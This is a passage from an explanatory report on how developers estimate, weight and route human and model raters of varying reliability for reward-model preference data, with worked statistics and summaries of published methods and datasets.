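| Emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 70.2% |

The emotion raters were trained and about equally good, so REALM had little to correct. On the other three tasks, across two model sizes, it gained 4.2 points on average when each item had one label. When the models could use every label, it beat the best alternative by an average of 1.6 points. That alternative was usually Dawid-Skene followed by ordinary training.

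These gains are probably larger than a developer would see with an ordinary crowd. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which made reliable and unreliable workers unusually easy to tell apart. For personal attacks, they took 150 workers from each end of a pool of 4,048.

The test of the REALM version with a score for each rater and task used three simulated raters and combined two sets of science questions with a set of riddles. In the hardest design, each rater was right 90% of the time on one set and 10% on the other two. The largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with REALM, compared with 54.9% with ordinary training and 64.8% with correct labels. REALM did better than ordinary training in all 27 combinations of model size, pattern of expertise and type of error.

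Ghiasvand and colleagues compared the rater-by-task matrix only with ordinary training and with correct labels, not with one score per rater. Their experiment therefore shows that modeling raters helped, but not how much of the gain came from separating the tasks. Their designs would also have made a comparison with single scores one-sided, because all three raters in each design had the same average reliability, so a single score could not have distinguished them. Real raters differ in overall care and ability as well as in specialty, and a single score would capture some of that.

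The simulation also supplied far more data than most developers have. Judging by the training set sizes, REALM had roughly 450 to 1,500 labels for each of the nine entries in its matrix, compared with about 18 in the earlier MultiPref example. Each simulated rater's reliability was also fixed within a task. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest letting expertise depend on the content of each question, but leave this for future work.

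REALM also estimates expertise less reliably when questions have only two options, as preference data does. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, one simulated rater was right 90% of the time. The mixture formula puts that rater's expertise at about 0.80, but REALM estimated 0.28, which corresponds to being right only 64% of the time. On the four datasets with more options, its estimates for equally accurate raters were between 0.81 and 0.99. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the two parts of the mixture are hardest to tell apart when there are only two options.

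The simulation itself may have made this worse. The other two raters were right 10% of the time. Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, and the formula can't represent anyone who does worse than that.

Training sometimes worked even when the reliability estimates were poor. REALM still ranked the good PIQA rater above the others, and the largest model reached 76% accuracy, compared with 26% for ordinary training and 78% with correct labels. But with nine bad raters and one good one, the mid-sized model reached only 44%, which is below chance. A developer might use such estimates to decide whose labels count for more, but they don't reliably measure how often people are right.

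### Flipping labels

A rater who is wrong nine times out of ten is informative if training can reverse their labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robots in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They gave each rater a trust value that works like β in the sharpness formula and can become negative during training.

All the raters were simulated. With three reliable raters and one who always favored the worse behavior, the method reached about 85% success on a task of sweeping an object into a hole, while a standard method that weighted all raters equally stayed near zero. On a walking task, the method also learned faster and reached higher scores than a version that used a Crowd-BT-style formula in the same reward network. However, that version lacked some steps the method used to stabilize training.

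The learned reward depends on whether most raters are reliable. In separate tests without a robot, the method learned the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it learned the reversed reward in all 200 and treated the reliable rater as the adversary. If most generalists share a misconception about heart drugs, the method could flip the cardiologist's labels in the same way.

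Hosseini and colleagues used one trust value per rater and left trust that varies by context to future work. They describe an earlier step in that direction by Czempin and colleagues (2025), who learned a reward and context-dependent expertise together. Czempin and colleagues mostly assumed that no rater was adversarial, and they used a small trusted set to choose among versions of the trained model.

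*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026) applies a similar idea without using rater identities. It gives each comparison its own weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given; at 0.5, it ignores the label; and at 0, it reverses the label. The formula is the same as Crowd-BT's, except that η belongs to the comparison instead of the rater. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly conflicts with the label.

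The trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it exceeded the win rate of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what one label can reveal. Suppose the developer knows the true score gap d between two answers, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. The best possible test for a reversed label is then wrong with probability

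1 / (1 + e^|d|)

That is 12% for a gap of 2 and 27% for a gap of 1. In practice, the developer has only the model's estimate of the gap. If the model has already learned the generalists' mistake, training may reverse an expert's correct label. The consistency proof assumes the initial model already points in the right direction.

### Weights from a trusted set

Data weighting uses a small set of trusted labels, rather than the consensus, to measure how useful each comparison is. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues calculated how a reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if a training comparison counted slightly more. They raised the weights of comparisons that would reduce this loss and lowered the weights of those that would increase it.

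They trained a small reward model on about 155,000 comparisons from users of Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. On a separate test set of the same size, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than equal weights. The best method that only selected a subset of the data reached 0.619.

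These figures imply a loss of about 0.68 with equal weights. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so by this measure the reward model had learned very little about technical questions from the equally weighted Arena votes. Overconfident mistakes can also raise the loss, so the model may have ranked answers better than this comparison suggests.

In Driss and colleagues' method, the weights depend on the subject but not on the rater. Two comparisons about the same chemistry question could get similar weights even if a chemist judged one and a teenager judged the other. In one version, a formula calculates the weight from a numerical summary of the comparison's text. A developer could add the rater's field or identity to that summary, so that the formula could learn whose labels help in which subject. The weights would then account for how raters' reliability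 varies by subject, and the trusted set would still provide an outside check on the consensus. Like gold questions, the trusted set would have to cover each subject.

### The comparison nobody has made

The table shows what each method assigned a reliability or weight to, and whether its tests let a rater's reliability differ by subject.

| Method | Unit that gets a reliability or weight | Test data | Rater's reliability varied by subject? |
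|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT and BoRaEM | Rater | Real workers, plus simulated spammers | No |
| RGPO | Rater, then comparison | Real raters; stand-in identities on HelpSteer2 | No |
| REALM, one score | Rater | Real workers and simulated raters | No |
| REALM, matrix | Rater and task | Three simulated raters | Yes, but without a one-score version for comparison |
| Trust-or-flip | Rater | Simulated raters | No |
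| Reliability-weighted DPO | Comparison | Deliberately flipped labels | No |
| Data weighting | Comparison | Real Arena votes | No; weights can follow the subject but not the rater |

Testing whether subject-dependent weights are worth having would require training three reward models on the same real comparisons, one with equal weights, one with a weight for each rater, and one with a separate weight for each rater in each subject. Checking the models against an independent answer key would then show which made the fewest mistakes in each subject. MultiPref could support a rough version of this test with a few broad subjects.

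The result would depend on why raters differ. If some people are careful with everything and others rush through everything, one weight per rater would capture most of the benefit. It would do little if most are careful but each knows only one field, because everyone's weight would be nearly the same. REALM's simulation tested only the second case, and the spammer experiments tested something close to the first.

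### Expert tastes and minority views

All methods that estimate reliability from the labels treat persistent disagreement as a sign of error. On matters of taste, a rater with a low reliability score may just be in the minority. Suppose 70% of raters like short answers and 30% like detailed ones, and everyone follows their taste 90% of the time. Short answers get 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of the labels, and an ordinary reward model learns a reward gap of 0.66 in their favor.

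A method that allows negative reliability would estimate that the minority is wrong 90% of the time and flip its labels. Short answers would then win 90% of the labels, and the reward gap would grow to 2.20. With a penalty strength of 1, a language model that initially wrote both kinds equally often would end up writing short answers 90% of the time instead of 66%. The minority would have been better off not taking part, because the method would count its labels as votes for short answers.

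Giving experts more weight causes a related problem. A cardiologist may deserve extra weight on a medical comparison for knowing the facts, but the cardiologist's label also reflects personal taste in tone, length and detail. If the loss applies one weight to the whole label, the reward model learns more of both the expert's knowledge and the expert's taste. The writing experiment described earlier shows that experts' tastes can differ sharply from those of ordinary readers.

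Ghiasvand and colleagues avoid the issue by limiting REALM to tasks with a reference answer. They contrast it with research that tries to preserve disagreement, such as Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" (2022), in which a developer openly chooses the mix of people whose judgments the model should reflect. This restriction works well for questions like whether it is safe to stop metoprolol, but it doesn't help with comparisons that mix facts and taste, which make up most chatbot preference data.

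RGPO partly addresses the problem of mixed data. Huang and colleagues say their estimated label need not be the single correct one. They report that contested comparisons about creative writing or personal advice get low weights, while factual ones on which raters agree get high weights. Neither side of a dispute over taste then has much effect on the model. The final model still learns mostly from questions on which people agree, so minority views are more left out than overruled.

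The same rule can also discount experts when they are right. If both experts on a MultiPref comparison choose the correct answer, both crowd workers choose the wrong one, and all four have similar reliability scores, RGPO will either drop the comparison as a tie or give it close to the minimum weight. Jha's figures imply that the two experts chose one answer and the two crowd workers chose the other in about 265 MultiPref comparisons. Some of those splits surely reflect taste rather than expertise, and an overall preference label doesn't show which ones, but these are also the comparisons on which hiring experts could make the most difference.

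Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings, which would let a developer apply subject-dependent reliability to truthfulness alone. Huang and colleagues used only MultiPref's helpfulness ratings, which leave more room for taste than its truthfulness ratings. Gold questions could also help explain a low reliability score. A rater who often disagrees with the others but answers the factual gold questions correctly probably has different tastes, and there is no reason to reduce that person's weight on style.

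## Choosing which rater sees which comparison

A developer who weights labels can only use the judgments that raters gave. Suppose a company has 100 raters, five of whom know about heart drugs, and sends each comparison to three raters at random. On 86% of the heart-drug comparisons, none of the three knows the subject. If the five are always right and everyone else guesses, even perfect weights give the correct answer on only 57% of the heart-drug comparisons. Sending each heart-drug comparison to one of the five would get every answer right with a third as many labels.

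Routing means deciding which rater judges which comparison. The developer has to do this before anyone has given a judgment, so they can base the decision only on the comparison's text and the raters' past records. Routing mistakes cost more to fix than bad weights, because the developer has to pay for a new label rather than just recalculate.

### What an expert's label is worth

Experts cost more than generalists, so the developer needs to know how many generalists one expert replaces. The table shows how many generalists must vote independently for their majority vote to be as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time.

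| Reliability of each generalist | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 75% | 5 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 60% | About 40 |
| 56% | About 110 |
| 54% | About 255 |
| 50% or less | No number is enough |

If a generalist's label costs $1, an expert's is worth up to $5 where generalists are right 75% of the time and up to $40 where they are right 60% of the time. An expert who charges $10 is therefore worth the fee only in the second subject, even though the expert is equally good at both. The 56% and 54% rows are rough conversions from GPQA and from lay judgments of medical answers, respectively. At those levels, almost any expert fee is worth paying.

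When raters share errors, reaching a given accuracy takes even more votes. Raters who are right 75% of the time on average might be right 83% of the time on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth. A majority vote of five such raters is right 87% of the time, and adding more votes cannot raise that above 90%.

Buying votes one at a time reduces the number a developer needs. If generalists are right 75% of the time, the developer can stop as soon as one answer leads by two votes. That answer is then right 90% of the time, after an average of 3.2 votes instead of five. If generalists are right 60% of the time, stopping at a lead of six gives 92% accuracy after about 25 votes, which is still a lot for one comparison about a drug.

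### Asking the best available rater

The simplest routing rule sends each comparison to the rater who is most reliable on it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this rule with four simulated raters, who compared clips of behavior from two control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and teaching a two-legged figure to walk. Each rater's sharpness, β, was highest for one region of behavior and declined outside it.

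Over five runs, choosing raters at random gave an average final reward of 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. Always asking the sharpest rater raised these averages to 756 and 890, also over only five runs. Results on the pole task varied so much between runs that the gain could be due to chance, but the gain on the walking task is too large for that.

Some comparisons fell outside everyone's specialty, because the two clips came from regions that belonged to different raters. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore tried picking pairs of similar clips. The walking reward rose from 890 to 950, but the pole reward fell to 580, possibly because comparing very similar clips gives the reward model little information. Picking pairs by both similarity and disagreement among several reward models gave 939 for walking and 794 for the pole. The earlier request for a drug-dose program has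 the same problem if one answer has a bug and the other has the wrong dose. A developer might do better to pair answers that differ in only one of these ways, so that some rater is qualified to choose between them.

The experiment gives an upper limit on what routing can achieve, because the algorithm knew every rater's specialty. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this isn't feasible with real people, whose expertise a developer can't observe directly. They also compared routing only with random assignment and an unweighted loss, so the results don't show how much routing adds once a developer already weights labels by subject.

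### When a less reliable rater is more informative

A less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) calculated how much each rater's answer could be expected to improve the learned scores, then asked the rater with the largest expected improvement, who was often one of the less reliable ones.

A perfect rater always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly better or far better, so their picks show which answer is better but not by how much. A rater who makes mistakes makes fewer of them as the gap in quality widens, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the gap is.

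In the sharpness formula, the information that one label gives about a true gap d is

β² · σ(βd) · (1 − σ(βd))

The table uses this to compare an expert with a β of 1 and a generalist with a β of 0.25.

| True gap | Generalist labels that one expert label is worth |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.26 |

Experts are most useful on close comparisons. At a gap of 6, the expert picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, so another expert label adds almost no information, and a generalist's label is nearly four times as informative. At a gap of 2, it takes a vote of 21 of these generalists to match the expert's accuracy on a single comparison. The table shows that only seven are needed to estimate the gap as well as the expert does when a reward model pools many labels and the loss includes each rater's β.

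Barnett and colleagues assume that the developer knows every β, and the advantage of noisy raters depends on that assumption. If the developer thinks a generalist's β is 0.25 but it is really 0.20, the developer will estimate a gap of 6 as 4.8, however many labels the generalist provides. If generalists share a misconception, their β is negative and the estimated gap has the wrong sign.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prove a similar result in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They take it as a reason to have people from other fields judge legal questions alongside lawyers, because outsiders can provide valuable insights. The proof doesn't support that much, because non-lawyers in their model know nothing that lawyers don't. Non-lawyers' labels are more informative than lawyers' only where the better answer is so obvious to lawyers that they almost never get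 it wrong.

### Weighing the answer against its cost

None of these rules determines when to stop asking raters for comparisons. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes that decision in its algorithm. At every step, the algorithm either acts on what it has learned so far, and benefits if it chose well, or pays a rater to compare two options. It plans several steps ahead and requests a comparison only if better decisions later seem likely to make up for the cost.

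In one test, the algorithm recommends AI conferences to a student. It can instead spend a day asking one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant to the student's work. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, so the first guesses, the second does little better than guessing, and the third is almost always right. Over 25 runs on each of 20 versions of the problem, the algorithm earned more reward than methods that asked questions on a fixed schedule, and it learned the relevance scores more accurately. When it could decide only when to ask, and the professor was chosen at random, it typically failed to find the best conference.

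That comparison overstates the algorithm's advantage, part of which came from being allowed to ask someone competent. The fixed-schedule methods always asked the professor with a β of 0.01, who picks the more relevant kind of paper only 52% of the time even when the scores differ by seven points.

A second experiment used COVID-19 tests as the raters in a simulated vaccine trial, with prices and accuracies (β) based on real data. A symptom survey cost $1.20 and had a β of 0.36, an antigen test $42 and 1.32, and a PCR test $62 and 2.54. The algorithm identified the best vaccine using few tests. A policy that vaccinated everyone and never tested earned slightly more reward but did not identify the best vaccine.

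These prices also show that a developer shouldn't simply buy the best rater or the cheapest. When two options are close in value, the information in a label is proportional to β². For the same money, the survey and the PCR test therefore provide about the same amount of information, and the antigen test provides less than half as much as either. A moderately skilled rater at nearly an expert's price could likewise be the worst buy.

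Freedman and colleagues give each rater a single β for all subjects. They also track every possible combination of scores, which works for three kinds of paper but not for a neural reward model, where they say a developer would need approximations. Still, their method for estimating β is simple enough to use elsewhere. All raters judge the same pair many times, or many pairs with the same gap in scores, and the log-odds of each rater's picks are proportional to that rater's β.

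*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with no information about each rater's reliability. The method ranks the raters by estimated reliability and asks the top two about each new case. It then calculates how probable the leading answer is and asks the next rater only if that probability is below a threshold. After each case, it updates every rater's estimated reliability with a method like Dawid and Skene's.

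On a set of tweets about the weather, this reached 88% accuracy with an average of six labels per tweet, compared with 12 when every tweet got the same number of labels. The "experts" were paid online workers for the tweets and a set of music clips, and six neural networks rather than doctors for images of brain tumors.

A stopping rule like this saves money on easy cases but can stop too early when raters make the same mistake. In the earlier heart-drug example, the Dawid-Skene model estimated that the two generalists were each 90% reliable and the cardiologist 60%. The method would send the comparison to the two generalists first. If both picked the soothing wrong answer, it would calculate a 99% probability that they were right and stop before the cardiologist saw the comparison.

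### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

In their later survey, Liu and colleagues note that many methods for selecting raters assume a person is equally expert in every context. Their method from the 2024 paper gives each rater a separate β for each subject. It also chooses the comparison and the rater together, because a label's value depends on both.

The reward model in this method scores an answer with a weighted sum of a few thousand features of the text. The weights are learned, and the plausible values for them occupy a region in a space with one dimension per feature. For every possible pairing of comparison and rater, the algorithm calculates how much the label would shrink the region's volume, then requests the label that would shrink it most. This favors comparisons about qualities the model hasn't yet learned to score, and raters who are competent in the subject.

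The main test used PRISM, the dataset of rated AI conversations. The researchers sorted raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, which gives 308 values of β. Each method was allowed 5,000 labels, and the resulting reward models then picked the best of two to four answers. The table shows the average score people had given the chosen answers, on PRISM's 100-point scale, when the methods collected labels in batches of 50 or 100.

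| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Rater only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

On PRISM, choosing both the rater and the comparison gained 0.5 to 1.0 points over random assignment. Choosing only the rater beat random assignment in one column of the results and lost to it in the other, so PRISM provides little evidence that rater selection helps by itself. In a simulation with 20 raters and five subjects, where the algorithm was given every β, the error in the learned reward fell from 3.3 with random choices to 2.2 with the rater chosen, 1.5 with the comparison chosen and 1.25 with both. As on PRISM, choosing the rater helped less than choosing the comparison.

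Small gains on PRISM aren't surprising. Its scores record what people liked, so a group's β on a topic may measure how typical its tastes are and not how much its members know. Liu and colleagues had to fix the scale of the β values, so they assumed that all 14 groups have the same β on one of the topics, which would be a bad assumption if the topic were medicine and one of the groups were doctors. Liu and colleagues also estimated the β values from existing preference data before the simulated purchases began, so the budget of 5,000 labels doesn't include the data used to find out who is good at what.

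### Asking a person or a model

Language models can also label comparisons, and they cost much less than people. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues, who released MultiPref, proposed predicting which comparisons need a person, buying human labels for those, and having a model label the rest. The difficulty is predicting where the model is wrong without paying a person to check.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use stronger models for this. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first predicts which of two answers a particular person would prefer. Three larger models make the same prediction, and their average serves as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model gives answer A a 90% chance and the larger ones give it 30%, the small model's expected squared error is

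0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57

If the larger models also predict 90%, the expected error is only 0.09. The method collects human labels for the comparisons with the largest expected errors.

The method can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, or to a group that the developer considers important. With both kinds of priority, human labels on 20% of the comparisons recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in performance between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. The "people" were profiles with synthetic preferences, so the experiment measured how well the method finds a small model's mistakes, not what real raters would have added. Ding and colleagues also studied whose preferences to learn rather than who knows the facts, but the same rule could give extra weight to a rare subject, which a developer maximizing the average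 improvement might never pay to have labeled.

The weakness is again that the models can share an error. If the small and large models all give the soothing answer about metoprolol a 95% chance, the expected error is below 0.05, and the comparison never reaches a person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a rule that can catch some of these mistakes. It selected new comparisons that resembled those on which the reward model had disagreed with human-verified labels, along with ones on which the reward model had low confidence. A confident mistake can therefore reach a person if the verified set already contains a similar one.

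### What companies have done

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that employs people to rate answers from Google's Gemini models, reportedly moved away from routing by expertise in December 2024. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on a TechCrunch report, raters were previously supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or math. Under the new guidelines, they were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the area, rather than skip prompts that need specialized knowledge. They could still skip harmful content that required special consent forms and prompts that were missing a lot of information. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better.

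Google replied that raters give feedback on style, format and other things besides content, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. The first point is fair, since someone who knows nothing about metoprolol can still tell whether an answer is readable. The note could also be valuable, because it records where a rater's competence ends. But this only helps if the form has separate ratings for style and accuracy, or if whoever uses the data reads the notes. If the rater gives one overall score, a wrong answer can score well because it is well written. Aggregating the ratings doesn't solve this if most raters have the same gap in their knowledge. And a developer who uses such ratings only to measure quality can still release the wrong version of a model.

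Nvidia took the opposite approach with its next preference dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that went to four pools of raters.

| Pool | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Agreement after filtering (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Standard | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and math | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
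| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The data company Scale AI ran the first three pools, and a translation company, Translated, ran the fourth. Three to five people judged each comparison and gave a short reason for their choice. They could search the web but not use a language model, which reduces the risk that they all copy the same wrong answer.

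Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. These scores were about ten points higher than those of earlier reward models. But the dataset was also more than four times as large as HelpSteer2's preference data and had harder, more varied prompts, so we can't tell from the scores how much the specialists contributed. Having the general pool also judge some of the science questions would have tested this directly.

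The high agreement isn't evidence of skill either. For each comparison, Nvidia kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. This would make almost any pool look consistent, and the general pool agreed as closely as the specialists did. The filter could also discard the label of the one person who noticed an error the others missed.

Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, although they had the strongest language models. They take this as a sign that specialist labels remain valuable. Later that year, xAI shifted its own hiring from generalist to specialist tutors. These decisions show that companies will pay for specialists, but they also hire them to write answers and grading criteria, so hiring alone doesn't show that specialists are better at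 choosing between two answers. Published methods don't settle the question either. Coyne found in 2026 that developers differ widely in how many raters they use, what qualifications they require and when they remove someone, and that their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

### How routing goes wrong

A degree is easy to check, but it is only indirect evidence of skill at judging answers. MultiPref's experts, for example, were not clearly more consistent than its crowd workers. Other easy-to-collect signals have problems too. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) warns that workers may misreport their background to get more work, and that less competent workers tend to overestimate how well they do. It also reports that the value of a worker's background depends on the task. American workers did better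 than Indian workers at analyzing American political blogs, but another study found no significant difference between the two groups at judging the relevance of search results.

An entrance test measures skill more directly, but a short one passes many non-experts. Suppose one applicant in ten is an expert who is right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 60% of the time. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, 93% of the experts pass and only 17% of the non-experts do. But non-experts outnumber experts nine to one, so they make up 62% of those who pass. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, their share falls to 32%. *CrowdOTA* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which describes a system for assigning tasks to online workers, adds that a test can't detect people who answer it carefully and then click at random once they are hired. Hidden gold questions can, but they cost money and sometimes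 eliminate good workers by mistake.

A company that has found real experts may still give them questions outside their fields. If it keeps only one reliability score per rater, a cardiologist with the pool's best track record on medical questions will also get contract disputes. Broad pools cause a milder version of the problem, since a physicist in a science and engineering pool can get a chemistry question.

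Sorting errors matter more for routing than for weighting, because expert subjects are usually rare. Suppose 2% of prompts are medical, and a classifier recognizes 90% of these but wrongly labels 2% of the other prompts as medical. Because there are 49 times as many other prompts, just over half of what the doctors see isn't medical. A tenth of the real medical questions go to generalists. The doctors will notice the nonmedical prompts and can send them back, but the generalists may not notice the medical ones, particularly if a question looks like something else, as when someone asks whether to stop a "heart pill" before a marathon.

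Successful routing also removes the overlap between raters' labels that is needed to check their reliability. If every heart-drug comparison goes to the same cardiologist, the Dawid-Skene model has no other labels to compare with the cardiologist's. HelpSteer3 had several labels per comparison but spread them over more than 6,400 people, an average of at most about 32 labels each. That is too few to estimate an individual's reliability well, even in one subject.

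Early bad luck can also exclude good raters permanently. Suppose a rater who is 80% reliable gets only two of the first four questions right. A system that always asks the rater with the highest estimated reliability will stop asking this one, so the estimate never improves. Freedman and colleagues warn that if estimates are biased against people with a certain background, such a system could systematically ask them less and leave out their perspectives.

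When a method always asks the raters with the highest estimated reliability, those who start well get a disproportionate share of the work. Bary and colleagues measured this imbalance on a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for extremely unequal ones. On the tumor images, always choosing the highest estimates gave 0.61 to 0.66. Ranking raters by the upper end of the plausible range for their reliability gave 0.09 to 0.13, because raters with few labels have wide ranges and so are asked more often. Unlike a neural network, a cardiologist who receives every heart-drug question might get tired.

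### Keeping some assignments random

A developer can avoid several of these failures by routing most comparisons and assigning the rest at random. The random assignments are needed because routing distorts measurements of raters' accuracy. Suppose half of all medical comparisons are easy and half are hard, and generalists are right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. If the router sends generalists only easy comparisons, their measured accuracy in medicine will be 90% instead of their real average of 70%, and the developer might decide it doesn't need doctors as raters.

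Suppose the router sends generalists 95% of the easy comparisons and 5% of the hard ones, choosing at random within each group. Their raw record of 88% is still misleading, but the developer knows the odds of each assignment and can correct for them. Counting each hard comparison 19 times as much as each easy one gives the true 70%. This correction is impossible if generalists have no chance of seeing a hard comparison.

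As an illustration, take a company with 100 raters, four broad subjects and a budget of 100,000 labels. It could spend the money as follows:

1. Qualifications and gold questions give each rater a starting estimate in each subject, pulled toward the average for similar raters.
2. About 90% of the labels go to whichever rater offers the most information for the price, with a limit on how many one person receives. If two people can judge a medical question and only one of them can also judge code, the other gets the medical question.
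3. The remaining 10% go to raters chosen at random, on comparisons that an expert in the subject has already judged. These second labels show how generalists do on questions they would not normally see.
4. Experts also check a random sample of the comparisons that only generalists have judged.

The third step yields 25 random labels per rater in each subject. The standard error is therefore about 0.09, which is too large to rank individuals. If the raters are split into ten groups of ten, the standard error for each group is about 0.03, which is small enough to tell whether software engineers, for example, can be trusted with law. Because the experts' labels are the reference, two experts should independently judge some of the comparisons. Otherwise an expert's mistake will count against every generalist who was right.

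The fourth step, in which experts check a random sample of comparisons, is the most expensive per label, but it can reveal mistakes that everyone makes confidently. A developer who tried to save money by checking only the comparisons on which generalists disagreed or the reward model was unsure would miss those mistakes. If a shared misconception has spoiled 1% of the generalists' comparisons, experts will find about five examples in 500 random checks, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. The developer can then search for similar comparisons and send them all to an expert.

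The share of comparisons assigned at random can shrink as the estimates improve, but it shouldn't fall to zero, because raters' reliability can change whenever the model they are judging changes. A routing table based on an older model's answers may send a newer model's answers to the wrong raters, and the only way to detect this is to collect new labels from raters who wouldn't normally get those questions.

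## Model judges and expert-written rubrics

Even with perfect routing, a person has to read every comparison. Developers of frontier models now automate much of that work. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result against a known solution or a set of tests, and the outcome becomes the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers use another language model as the judge, often with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a specific prompt. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on rubrics as "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for such tasks.

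Developers report using model judges in training. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a combination of automatic checks and the model's judgments of its own work. It also wrote a rubric for every simulated tool-use task and had a model judge filter the attempts. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that CompassMax-V3-Thinking received a reward of 1 whenever a judge model considered its answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. According to Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, DeepSeek replaced ordinary reward models with a model judge when training V4 on tasks that are hard to verify. This reduced the need for human labels, but the judge still needed rubric-guided data. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics beat using either alone.

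These accounts show which kinds of feedback developers use, but not how much of each. Developers also still use human comparisons. Nvidia, for example, collected more than 40,000 for HelpSteer3 in 2025.

### How reliable a judge is in each subject

A model judge is a rater, so its reliability can also vary by subject. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, now long obsolete, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose between two answers to 25 prompts in their own field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. In both fields, it agreed 80% of the time with lay people who judged the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers tune models mainly on lay people's preferences.

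Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four percentage points in each field, which is only one prompt out of 25. The written explanations are more informative. GPT-4 often overlooked errors that the specialists considered harmful, and it tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, whereas the specialists wanted answers that a client could easily follow.

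Later model judges have come closer to matching specialists in some tests. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades medical answers against physician-written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the same for computer science reports, and also collected figures from other benchmarks of research reports.

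| Subject | Judge with specialists | Specialists with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 64% | 75% | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Mental health | 60% | 72% | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Medicine (HealthBench) | 55–75% | 55–75% | Borgohain and Mariathas |
| Computer science (ScholarQA-CS2) | 52% | 55% | Hwang and colleagues |
| Science (OpenScholar) | 50% | 68% | Hwang and colleagues |
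| Many fields (ResearchQA) | 75% | 84% | Hwang and colleagues |
| General research (DeepResearch Bench) | 71% | 68% | Hwang and colleagues |

The studies used different tasks and rules for ties, so the figures can be compared only within a row. In most rows, the judge agrees with specialists somewhat less often than the specialists agree with each other.

Weak judges vary more in reliability from subject to subject than strong ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared five models' verdicts on whether answers met given criteria with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini matched the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on science (68%) than on medicine (62%), while GPT-5 matched the panel on 93% in both. In medicine, 37% of Qwen's verdicts credited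 a criterion that the panel rejected, and only 1% rejected one that the panel credited. The panel's members are also models, but they matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other.

Measuring reliability by subject costs much less for models than for people, who would each have to answer gold questions in every subject. A developer can run any number of judges on the same 200 gold comparisons in each of ten subjects. These 2,000 expert-checked labels give each judge's reliability in each subject with a standard error of about 0.03, and the developer can reuse them when a new judge comes out.

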